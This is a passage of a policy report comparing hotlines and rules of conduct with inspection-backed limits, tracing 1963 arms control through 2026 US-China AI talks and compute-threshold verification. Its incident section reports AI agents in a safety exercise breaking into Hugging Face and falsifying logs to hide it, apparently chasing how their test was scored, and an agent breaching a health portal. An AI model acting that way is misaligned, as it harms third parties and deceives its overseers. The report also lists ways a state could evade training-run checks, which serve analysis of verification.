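# Confidence-building measures versus formal verification as routes to restraint between rivals

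## What confidence-building measures and formal verification are

Confidence-building measures and formal verification are two ways rival states try to keep a dangerous competition under control. A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step such as a hotline, advance notice of military exercises, a rule of conduct or an exchange of data. It lowers the chance that one side misreads the other or that an accident grows into a war, without checking whether anyone has kept to a limit. Formal verification is a set of agreed procedures for checking whether a party is keeping to a limit it has accepted, and can include inspections on the rival's territory. The United States and the Soviet Union tried both in 1963 and made much more progress with CBMs.

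### The hotline and the test ban of 1963

On 20 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, American and Soviet representatives in Geneva signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), which set up a direct teleprinter link between their capitals. A cable circuit ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Moscow would write in Russian and Washington in English. Each government agreed to keep its own end working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. The agreement did not limit any weapons or require either side to show the other anything. Kennedy (1963), in *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, presented it as a limited but practical step to reduce the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation".

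Less than seven weeks later the two governments and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests stayed legal as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing state's borders, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. These were the only tests that called for inspectors, because a state could detect an explosion in the open air from a distance, but a tremor in the ground might be an earthquake. In April 1962 the American and British governments had conceded that there were "a great many cases" in which their instruments could not tell earthquakes from underground explosions, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The Western governments therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors.

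The two sides then argued over how many inspections to allow each year. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* dates the Soviet offer of three, against an American suggestion of twenty, to August 1960. Moscow withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". After the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev returned to the idea, and in a letter of 19 December 1962 he accepted two or three inspections a year. He believed that Washington had already come down to that range because of two conversations, held without an interpreter, between the American negotiator Arthur Dean and a Soviet deputy foreign minister. The Soviet side understood Dean to have said two to four, while Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten, as the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* recounts. Kennedy corrected the number, which looked like bad faith to Moscow. A Soviet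 official told the American editor Norman Cousins that his leaders felt "hoodwinked", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*. The dispute over inspections was therefore partly a misunderstanding of the kind that confidence-building measures exist to prevent.

The two sides exchanged technical papers, including a Soviet list of 73 seismic stations, over ten meetings in January 1963 before Moscow broke off the talks, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meetings. By April the West was asking for seven inspections and the Soviets were offering three. Kennedy and Macmillan attributed this gap to "two different lines of reasoning" in a joint letter to Khrushchev, which the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963) reproduces. Khrushchev also wanted to fix the quota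 and leave the procedures for later, while Kennedy and Macmillan wanted to know how an inspection would work before they settled on a number.

The two lines of reasoning were older than the test-ban talks. *The politics of verification*, Allan Krass's chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces them back to 1946. American negotiators regarded a promise to disarm without assured control as an empty gesture, while their Soviet counterparts regarded inspection without disarmament as espionage. Because their premises were so far apart, seismology could not supply a number both sides would accept. Daley (2026) argues more strongly in *Proving the Negative* that three and seven were both political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. He allows that instruments limit the range within which politicians can argue. The 1963 case needs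 that qualification, because there would have been much less to argue about if earthquakes had been easy to tell from underground explosions.

In early July Khrushchev changed course and proposed a limited ban that required no inspections. On 15 July he refused to allow even one. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, report that he compared American assurances about spying to a cat's promise to eat the mice in a room and leave the bacon. The negotiators finished the limited treaty in ten days. Testing continued underground for three more decades. Kennedy had won the support of his military chiefs by promising a vigorous underground programme.

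Daley tells the story as a warning to people designing limits on advanced AI. His test case is an agreement between the United States and China to declare and monitor every training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) that uses more than an agreed amount of computing, known as a compute threshold.

### What each route restrains

Restraint here means holding back from a capability or a kind of conduct because one expects the rival to hold back too. The hotline addressed conduct and accidents. It left both arsenals as they were and gave each leader a way to explain what his forces were doing. The test ban limited capability, since a state that cannot test in the open air loses one way of developing weapons. The parties did not agree to on-site inspection in 1963, but each could monitor the ban they signed with its own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which diplomats call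 national technical means.

Both agreements count as arms control as Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined it in 1961. They used the term for military cooperation between potential enemies, which they saw, in Daley's paraphrase, as an enlargement of military strategy. *The Theory and the Technology of Verification* lists the three aims on which analysts of those years agreed: to make war less likely, to cut the political and economic cost of preparing for it, and to limit its scope and violence if it came. Schelling and Halperin's definition doesn't require fewer weapons or friendship, so a teleprinter line and a treaty with inspectors both qualify.

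The narrower terms are used less consistently. *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, defines CBMs as actions that states take, alone or together, to build trust and prevent inadvertent conflict, generally through transparency, notification and monitoring. This definition nearly includes verification. In the introduction to SIPRI's *Verification*, Krass observes that CBMs in the broadest sense do include it, since showing that one keeps a treaty also builds confidence. He nonetheless follows the customary usage, in which CBMs are the measures that grew out of the 1975 Helsinki conference to reduce fears of surprise attack in Europe. The most workable dividing line is whether there is a limit to check. A state that announces a military exercise, for example, has not agreed to limit the size of its army.

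In verification, monitors gather data, analysts process and interpret them, and someone then decides whether an odd event is a violation and how much it matters. Krass notes that judgement and politics play a larger part at each successive stage, so people who agree on the evidence may still disagree about what it means.

In computer science, "formal verification" means a mathematical proof that a program or circuit meets its specification. Arms inspectors instead collect evidence and reach a judgement. In this report, "formal" refers to procedures that states have agreed on, even in discussions of AI.

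### Measures in order of intrusion

The table runs roughly from the measures that ask least of a state to those that ask most.

| Measure | Example | What the rival learns | What it cannot learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | A pledge not to use nuclear weapons first | The policy that a government will state in public | Whether its war plans match |
| Hotline | The Washington–Moscow link of 1963 | The other leader's own account of an event, quickly | Whether the account is true |
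| Notification | Notice of manoeuvres by more than 25,000 troops, under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 | That a large exercise is coming | Whether it is cover for an attack, and what goes on below the threshold |
| Conduct rule | The US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 | How the other navy's captains behave in an encounter | How strong the fleet is, or what it is for |
| Data exchange | The agreed data base of SALT II, the strategic arms treaty of 1979 | The other side's own count of its forces | What the count leaves out |
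| Observers | Foreign observers at peaceful nuclear explosions, under a US–Soviet treaty of 1976 | What the host lets its guests see at one event | What happens elsewhere, or after they leave |
| National technical means | Photographic satellites and seismographs | Large, visible or noisy things, such as missile silos and tests in the open air | What goes on under a roof; in 1963, whether some tremors were bombs |
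| On-site inspection | Visits to missile sites under the INF Treaty of 1987 | What stands at one site on one day, perhaps with secrets unrelated to the limit | What stands at places the inspectors never visit |
| Continuous monitoring | Tamper-proof cameras of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in nuclear plants | What passes the camera, for months or years | What happens at a plant nobody declared, and what the owner intends |

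The order is partly a matter of custom. Diplomats call satellites non-intrusive because no foreigner enters the country, yet a satellite can gather far more than an observer invited to a military manoeuvre. Krass compared the watched state to a householder. Strangers photograph the property from the air, monitor the householder's calls and letters, and question visitors, all without crossing the fence. He concluded that intrusiveness is subjective and largely stopped using the word.

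The two routes overlap around the middle of the table. A data exchange between rivals is only a confidence-building measure if no ceiling is attached, but under a treaty limit the same figures become the baseline for verification. Observers become inspectors once they have a right to visit and a rule to check, so the 1986 Stockholm Document, a set of European CBMs with inspection attached, is hard to classify as either. Even satellites need some cooperation, because a rival can hide things from them. Recent treaties in Krass's survey therefore forbid the parties to interfere with each other's national technical means or obstruct them by deliberate concealment. The automatic seismic stations that Soviet and American scientists discussed in 1962 also fell in between, since they involved placing instruments on the rival's soil but no inspectors.

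Eisenhower's 1955 "Open Skies" proposal shows that rivals can disagree about whether a measure builds confidence. He proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their military establishments and allow free reconnaissance flights over both countries, to lessen the fear of surprise attack. Washington did fear such an attack, but American planners also lacked good targeting data for a nuclear strike on Soviet forces, which the flights would have supplied. Even if the United States sincerely meant the offer as reassurance, the Soviet Union could reasonably see it as a way to gather intelligence, and Moscow refused.

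### Trust, confidence and the purposes of verification

Trust and confidence in compliance are different, though the two are confused in ordinary speech. Trust is the expectation that the other side will not exploit one's restraint, so it concerns intentions. Confidence in compliance is the narrower belief, based on evidence, that the other side keeps a particular rule. A government can be sure of a rival's missile count and still distrust its intentions.

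An old case shows the difference. *The Theory and the Technology of Verification* retells Xenophon's account of a Greek army leaving Persia some 2,400 years ago while a Persian force watched it and each side grew more suspicious of the other. The Greek commander proposed a meeting to ease the suspicion, and at the banquet that followed the Persians slaughtered the Greek commanders. Schelling commented that in such a position one wants "to be as confident as the true state of affairs justifies". The meeting had made the commander more confident without giving him better grounds for confidence.

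SIPRI's chapter points out that monitors can prove a state has broken a rule but can never prove it has kept the rule everywhere, since they may have missed a breach. Negotiators therefore speak of "adequate" verification, which assures each party that nobody can cheat on a militarily significant scale without being detected in time to cancel the advantage. This standard tolerates small violations, so a government that tolerates none can always find the arrangements inadequate.

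In his conclusion for SIPRI, Krass gives verification two purposes. It discourages cheating, because a state that breaks the rules has to expect the others to find out, and it reassures the parties by showing them that everyone is keeping to the treaty. The two aims overlap but can conflict. A system designed to catch every violation produces false alarms and ambiguous findings that increase suspicion, while one designed mainly to reassure encourages complacency and tempts the parties to stretch the rules. Krass gives the example of a SALT II rule that barred a modified missile from having a lifting capacity more than 5 per cent above that of the earlier version. If instruments can detect a change of that size with only about 50 per cent confidence, a strict monitor will raise alarms over missiles that comply, and a relaxed one will let some violations pass.

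### Scoring how strong verification is

Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, tried to score the strength of verification on a single scale from 0 to 100. They worked with a database of 31 arms control agreements during a two-day research sprint that Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament held in April 2026. The score combines six variables: the number of verification mechanisms, the depth of inspectors' access, whether the inspectors are independent of the parties, whether inspections start automatically or a state can delay or refuse them, what the agreement provides on national technical means, and how many phases of a weapon's life the mechanisms cover. The number of mechanisms and the depth of access each have a weight of 2.0, and automatic triggers and phase coverage each have a weight of 1.5. Inspector independence and national technical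 means count for less because the team regards them as institutional architecture.

START I, the US–Soviet strategic arms treaty of 1991, has the highest score at 58.69, followed by its successor New START at 56.84 and the INF Treaty at 53.74. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no negotiated verification protocol, scores 18.82. Open Skies, which is now a treaty and which Horowitz and Scharre class with the measures against miscalculation, scores 36.47. That is above the average for agreements on high-risk weapons, which in turn average 13.97 points more than agreements on low-risk ones. Wan and colleagues attribute the exceptions to politics: Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand inspection of each other, and multilateral talks seldom produce that symmetry.

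The decimals suggest more precision than the method has. The team chose the weights, and anyone can change them in its interactive tool and get a different ranking. The score also rates only an agreement's provisions, not what inspectors later did or whether anyone cheated. The Antarctic Treaty gets only 17.35, although, as SIPRI's introduction notes, it allows any party unlimited on-site inspection. The formula rewards having many mechanisms, so it probably undervalues a single broad right. Political symmetry is not among the six variables, so the explanation rests on the team's reading of the cases. Some high-scoring agreements also failed to last. The United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which ranks fourth at 48.82, and the parties failed to renew New START, which ranks second.

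## The case for starting with hotlines and rules of conduct

American and Soviet negotiators argued for years about how many inspections a test ban needed and never settled on a number. For the hotline, they only had to agree on the circuits, the languages and who would maintain each end. Advocates of confidence-building measures for AI want the United States and China to begin with agreements like the hotline. They argue that some dangers threaten both governments however the competition turns out, and that the two can reduce those dangers before they agree on what to limit or how to verify those limits.

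### Why rivals can agree on them first

Hotlines and rules of conduct are meant to prevent wars that start by accident or misreading. Horowitz and Scharre recount in their CNAS paper that after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow accepted that war might come but shared an interest in making sure that it came only by deliberate decision. AI adds new ways for a war to start by mistake. An uncrewed ship patrolling disputed waters will follow its programming even where the rules no longer fit the situation, and its owners cannot call it back if it has lost radio contact. In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre wrote that no AI system understood a broad instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". Models have since become much better at following loose instructions, but when a rival's uncrewed ship fires on one of its vessels, a government still has to guess whether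 anyone ordered the shot.

Measures against these dangers take few resources and reveal little. The sender of a hotline message decides what goes into it, and a state can explain how it tests military AI without revealing what a particular system can do. The American military already does something similar when it encourages other countries to conduct legal reviews of new weapons but keeps its own reviews private. Rules of conduct also suit software because anyone nearby can see how a rival's drone behaves. Limits on its programming are hard to check because outsiders cannot see how it is programmed.

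Rivals can also agree to a hotline whatever each believes about who is ahead. A cap on capability would require the leader to stop extending its lead and the follower to stop trying to overtake. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks this competition complicates any talks on AI cooperation. VOA reports that he told a panel that the United States has the advantage but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more room to approve the talks, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

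A state also loses less if its rival cheats. Horowitz and Scharre think the ideal rule is one that a state would harm itself by breaking. An army that gives no quarter, for example, faces enemies who will not surrender. They make a similar argument about a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. A government would probably sign only if it already kept humans in control, so it would lose little if its rival broke the promise. This argument works only where a state would behave the same way without an agreement, and there the agreement mainly gives the rival information. The argument does not show that a CBM can make a state give up something it wants.

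### What researchers and officials have proposed

Horowitz and Scharre put forward their measures as ideas to examine, without advocating any of them, and gave the drawbacks of each.

| Measure | What states would do | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Talks between academics | Let experts outside government discuss military AI | The talks commit no government to anything, which limits their benefit |
| Talks between militaries | Answer a rival's questions about an autonomous vehicle bound for a contested area | They are hardest to hold when trust is lowest |
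| Code of conduct | Write down shared principles for military AI | A state that holds back because of the code is exposed if the rival cheats |
| Openness about testing | Publish how they test military AI, without technical detail | The rival may learn to build more effective weapons |
| Joint civilian research on AI safety | Have scientists cooperate, as in the Apollo–Soyuz space mission of 1975 | The results may also improve the rival's military systems |
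| Markings | Use paint, lights or radio signals to show how autonomous a vehicle is | The owner may lie, and an observer may misread the signal |
| Off-limits areas | Keep autonomous systems out of places such as demilitarised zones and airliner routes | The riskiest areas are often those whose ownership states dispute |
| Human control of nuclear launches | Rule out systems that would retaliate automatically | A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike gives up a deterrent |

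The two rows on testing and research raise a problem. A rival whose weapons malfunction less often is less likely to start a war by accident but more likely to win one. Each government would have to decide whether it fears a rival's reliable weapons more than unreliable ones.

The most developed proposal in the paper is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. Horowitz and Scharre also look back to prize law, the rules European states developed from the 12th century onwards for ships in wartime. Warships and privateers were out of touch with their governments for long periods, so the rules set out which ships captains could attack, what markings to use, when they could use force and how to treat cargo and crews. Autonomous vehicles that operate out of contact pose a similar problem. The proposed agreement would set rules for how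 these vehicles behave near other countries' forces. It could also provide for notice of deployments in disputed areas, consultation between militaries and a hotline for incidents as they happen. It would not have to be legally binding, but states would probably need to write it down so that everyone knew what to expect.

A state could begin alone, by announcing that its autonomous ships will fire only if fired on first. If every navy did the same, none of their autonomous ships would start an exchange of fire. Such rules break down when a state gains by breaking them. Submarines in the First World War could not follow prize law without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. American and Chinese ships and aircraft have also continued to have incidents despite agreements in 1998 and 2014. Still, there has been some Chinese interest in CBMs.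 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), called in February 2020 for CBMs with the United States that would include military AI, and he too cited the 1972 agreement.

Private companies develop most of the largest AI models, so states alone cannot make commitments about them. OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab addressed this problem at a workshop in 2022. Its proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), list six measures. Two of them, hotlines and the sharing of incident reports, come from the older practice of confidence-building between states. The other four are closer to what AI companies already do: publishing descriptions of a model's abilities and risks, marking AI-generated content, testing models jointly for dangerous behaviour, and sharing datasets and evaluations. A company can adopt several of these without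 waiting for a treaty. Ioana Puscas's 2024 report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) considers confidence-building measures for AI from a multilateral perspective, beyond the two leading powers.

The 2026 proposals focus on incidents and on testing before release. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do within its own system to reduce them. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?", 2026), Gilad Abiri suggests discussing the duties that developers must meet before they release a system. Such duties would go further than a hotline because they would change what companies do at home. Each government could enforce them without foreign inspectors, but the other government would then see only the rules, not how strictly companies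 followed them.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing, 2023 to 2026

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to open government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay in human hands, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Horowitz and Scharre had listed much the same promise almost four years earlier. It matched what the U.S. government, at least, already wanted for its own reasons.

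The Trump administration took up AI again through the trade talks. On 24 September 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, during talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had met to create a dialogue in which each country could notify the other of threats (Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). American officials announced plans for an incident line before Trump and Xi met in Washington that week, but the two-day summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, Institute for Security and Technology, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

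The summit statements committed the leaders to the incident channel, a line between the two governments for warnings about serious AI incidents. They also committed them to a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November. China's foreign ministry called the dialogue the China-US AI Dialogue, while the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and claimed that both leaders had agreed to that wording. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent added that the two sides would share methods for testing models and create a direct way to alert each other, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

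Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, a much wider rule. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks recorded the understanding. Xinhua reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems either. The public evidence that both presidents accepted such a rule is therefore one American official's account of a private conversation.

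The talks did not slow the competition over chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi met anyway, amid a scandal over suspected spying and chip smuggling that had brought down the head of Nvidia. This supports the claim that rivals can discuss accidents without settling what each side may have.

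It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News, gives 27 November as the date both sides had confirmed. On 24 November Caixin still described the round as due that month. It is also unclear what, if anything, was decided about what would trigger a warning, who would staff the channel or what companies would have to report. The lack of news does not show that the meeting fell through, because China's commerce ministry made the September dialogue public only afterwards, in a briefing mostly about tariffs and trade councils.

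The two militaries have been holding separate talks. Their defence ministers agreed in October 2025 to set up military communication channels. A working group on crisis communication and prevention met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, and a second group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. The militaries were also trying to finish a memorandum on preventing accidents, but differing views within the American administration had slowed it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

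### One incident, from the company to the rival capital

Suppose an American company is testing AI agents, programs that carry out online tasks by themselves, and some escape the test and break into a Chinese hospital's network. Two events in 2026 came close to this. VOA reports that during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

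The company first has to notice the escape and report it. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July an attack that had taken place between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). With a similar delay, the hospital would spend a week dealing with an unexplained attack. A company that knows what happened may still prefer to keep quiet, since a report invites lawsuits and bad publicity. Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Trump has vowed to oppose any international regulation that would "control or stifle" the technology, though he has also said, according to Fox News, that he and Xi both want regulations.

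Next the American government has to decide whether the report meets the threshold agreed with China for alerting Beijing. In the Straits Times preview of the talks, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. Triolo expects a likely trigger to be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country, so the hospital case would qualify as soon as the agents got in. Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, so Washington might have no duty to call until the hospital's systems failed. The Hugging Face breach would meet Triolo's test, because the company is based in the United States, but perhaps not Chan's, because the visible damage may not have been severe enough. The Australian breach might meet neither, since the portal belonged to a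 third country. Yet the two breaches were the best evidence available of what such agents could do. A low threshold would bring more cases like these into the channel, along with many that do not matter.

The government might also have reasons to stay silent about an incident that clearly qualified. A full warning could reveal what an unreleased model can do, or how its developer failed to contain it. Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

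A hotline also needs people to make and answer the calls. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that, by 17 November, public statements had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Triolo suggests technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants incidents that touch nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure to reach both leaders quickly. Finance and trade officials have led the AI dialogue while defence officials run the crisis talks, which makes this harder because an AI agent inside a military network would concern both groups. A government can also close a line in anger, as Beijing did when it suspended a hotline with Washington in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited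 Taiwan. The two countries agreed to reopen it in November 2023 but used it little afterwards, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

Finally, Beijing has to decide whether to believe the warning. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 15 November that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". Part of the warning is easy to test, because if Washington passes on the addresses the agents are using and the times they got in, the hospital's engineers can look for them and shut them out. Washington's claim that nobody sent the agents is harder to test. The evidence would be in the company's records of what the agents did and why, and the Hugging Face agents tried to falsify theirs. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated that attack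 and judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored. China would have to trust a similar finding from an American investigator or ask for access to an American company's records, which comes close to inspection.

### A warning that nobody can check and a channel that limits nothing

Opponents of starting with CBMs can object that the receiver of a warning cannot check the part that matters most, and that a channel does not limit what either country builds. A government that has attacked on purpose could also use the channel to claim the attack was an accident and gain time.

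Advocates accept that a hotline sets no limits on AI. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows, and Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If they are right, refusing to start with a hotline in 2026 would leave the two governments with no agreement on AI accidents. The governments would need a hotline even with a limit on training runs, because agents trained below the limit can still break into a hospital's network.

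Advocates answer the objection about checking by pointing out that governments use a channel more than once. The receiver can verify the technical details of each warning on its own networks, so it builds up a record of whether the sender tells the truth. A government that passes off an attack as an accident risks ruining that record and not being believed when it has a real accident. This argument works only if there are enough small incidents to build a record on. If only a disaster justifies a call, neither side will have any experience of the other's warnings when the first one comes. Advocates therefore have good reason to want a low threshold for calling, even if it leads to some unnecessary calls. A record of honest warnings would still be weak evidence in the worst case, because a government planning a major attack might think it worth sacrificing its reputation.

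Neither reply does much for the November understanding on military decisions, which is a limit on conduct rather than a warning. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. Horowitz and Scharre could argue that a promise about nuclear launches needs little checking because most signatories would want to keep it anyway. Other military operations offer more reason to cheat. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the PLA has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions and act faster than its adversaries. A commander who suspected the other side of dropping human approval would be under pressure to drop it too. Neither side could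 easily confirm the suspicion, because a missile launched by a machine looks the same on radar as one a person approved.

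## The case for limits backed by inspection

Mutual suspicion also hinders any attempt to slow AI development. A government that slows down because its rival has promised to do the same cannot be sure the rival is keeping its word. Advocates of inspection conclude that rivals will limit a valuable capability only if each can check what the other is doing.

### Why a promise is not enough

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, gives an example in which carelessly secured AI systems would make it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction. If only one state takes care with its systems, it weakens its own industry and still faces the danger from other states' systems. Even a government that wants every country to slow down therefore has reason not to go first.

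Statements from both sides in September 2026 fit this pattern. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown on safety grounds, but in the same essay he described a Chinese lead as gravely dangerous to America and everyone else. Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. A slowdown by American companies alone could give China the lead Amodei fears, while one that froze the current ranking would stop China from catching up, which Beijing objects to.

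*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) draws on the political scientist James Morrow's study of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare". His evidence is about wartime conduct, so it supports the argument about peacetime development only by analogy.

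Some agreements work without inspectors. Lamberth and Scharre point out that the bans on landmines and cluster munitions require only openness about destroying stockpiles, and that the SALT treaties relied on each side's own intelligence. Neither precedent fits AI well. Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable, and both governments regard advanced AI as very valuable. Satellites could count missile silos but cannot show what a data centre's computers are doing. States have relied on formal verification mainly for weapons that a rival could develop in secret, such as nuclear and chemical weapons, and a training run is more like those than like a missile silo.

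### How likely detection has to be

Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every violation, as long as they catch enough of them, early enough, that a state would expect to lose by cheating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state would gain 60 from a secret training run that nobody discovers, lose 40 if inspectors discover it, and neither gain nor lose by keeping the rule. If the chance of discovery is p, the state can expect 60 × (1 − p) − 40 × p from cheating, or 60 − 100p. This is zero when p is 0.6, so above 0.6 the state does better by complying.

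If the inspectors discover the run only after the state has finished training the model, rivals can still punish the state but cannot undo the training, so its loss might fall from 40 to 10. The expected value of cheating becomes 60 − 70p, and the chance of discovery must exceed six in seven, or about 0.86, for compliance to be the better choice. A 70 per cent chance of finding the run would therefore deter the state only if inspectors found it before training finished.

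| Case | Gain if nobody discovers the run | Result if inspectors discover it | Chance of discovery at which compliance pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors discover the run early | 60 | −40 | 0.60 |
| Inspectors discover it after training | 60 | −10 | 0.86 |
| Inspectors discover it after training, and the model is worth more than the penalty | 60 | +10 | None |
| Inspectors discover it early, but a secret lead would be decisive | 600 | −40 | 0.94 |

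The longer a violation goes undiscovered, the smaller the penalty. Baker and colleagues list responses that include ceasing to comply, sanctions, export controls and, at the extreme, attacks. The most believable threat is to stop complying, since a rival loses little by doing so. But this cancels the violator's advantage only if the rival still has time to train a comparable model. The Cold War standard of "adequate" verification likewise required discovering violations in time to cancel the advantage.

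Inspectors are also less likely to find a shorter run. If they have a 20 per cent chance of discovering a run each month, they will find a five-month run about 67 per cent of the time and a three-month run only 49 per cent of the time. A state with enough chips to finish quickly could therefore gain by cheating under inspections that would deter a slower one. This is a reason to look for violations before a run begins, while a state is still gathering the chips.

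The last row of the table concerns how much a lead is worth. Daley thinks the US and China could plausibly agree to warn each other of large training runs if neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. If one of them does, the leader has little reason to accept monitoring. Inspection can support restraint when the stakes are high, but adequate inspections are much harder to design when a government thinks winning would settle the competition for good.

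### Why the proposals measure computation

Daley's rule is a useful example of how the checks would work. It would require the United States and China to declare and monitor training runs above a compute threshold, but would not limit how powerful a model either country could build. A state would break the rule by training a large model in secret.

Computation is easier to account for than the other inputs to AI development. Baker and colleagues note that electricity has many other uses, while data and algorithms take up little physical space. The largest models need thousands of specialised chips running for months. Arms inspectors are used to measuring physical things. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under the INF Treaty measured neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted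 one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable test for harmful behaviour before it happens. A compute threshold gives inspectors something physical to measure, but compute reflects the effort that went into a model, not what the model can do.

Critics object that training compute is becoming a worse proxy for capability. Scher and Thiergart (2024) largely concede this in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They chose large training runs as their example partly because a limit on them is easy to define, and they expect the size of a run to become a less useful sign of danger. Developers can make a finished model more capable by training it further or giving it more compute when it answers, and better algorithms let them do more with the same chips. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, then after three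 years a run at the threshold would produce a model that had once needed eight times as much compute.

Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement can hold back a given capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Inspectors could also check compliance with rules about large-scale deployment, such as a requirement to test a model for dangerous abilities before release. This approach works well for rules meant to give warning, provided that governments keep revising the threshold. It is less suited to stopping anyone from building a particular capability, because that would eventually require limits on chip production or on expensive research, which Baker and colleagues describe as a costly option.

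### Following a secret run through the checks

A state could evade limits on AI training in four ways. It could declare the work but describe it falsely, for example by passing off training as inference, which is running a finished model for users. It could describe the run honestly and hope nobody noticed that it broke a rule. It could use spare capacity in a declared data centre, or build a data centre that nobody knew about. Baker and colleagues adapted a framework used by the International Atomic Energy Agency to cover all four. They point out that a rational cheater will choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check.

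They propose six layers of verification. Each layer, if fully developed, could cover all four ways of cheating.

| Layer | What inspectors could learn | How a state might evade it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
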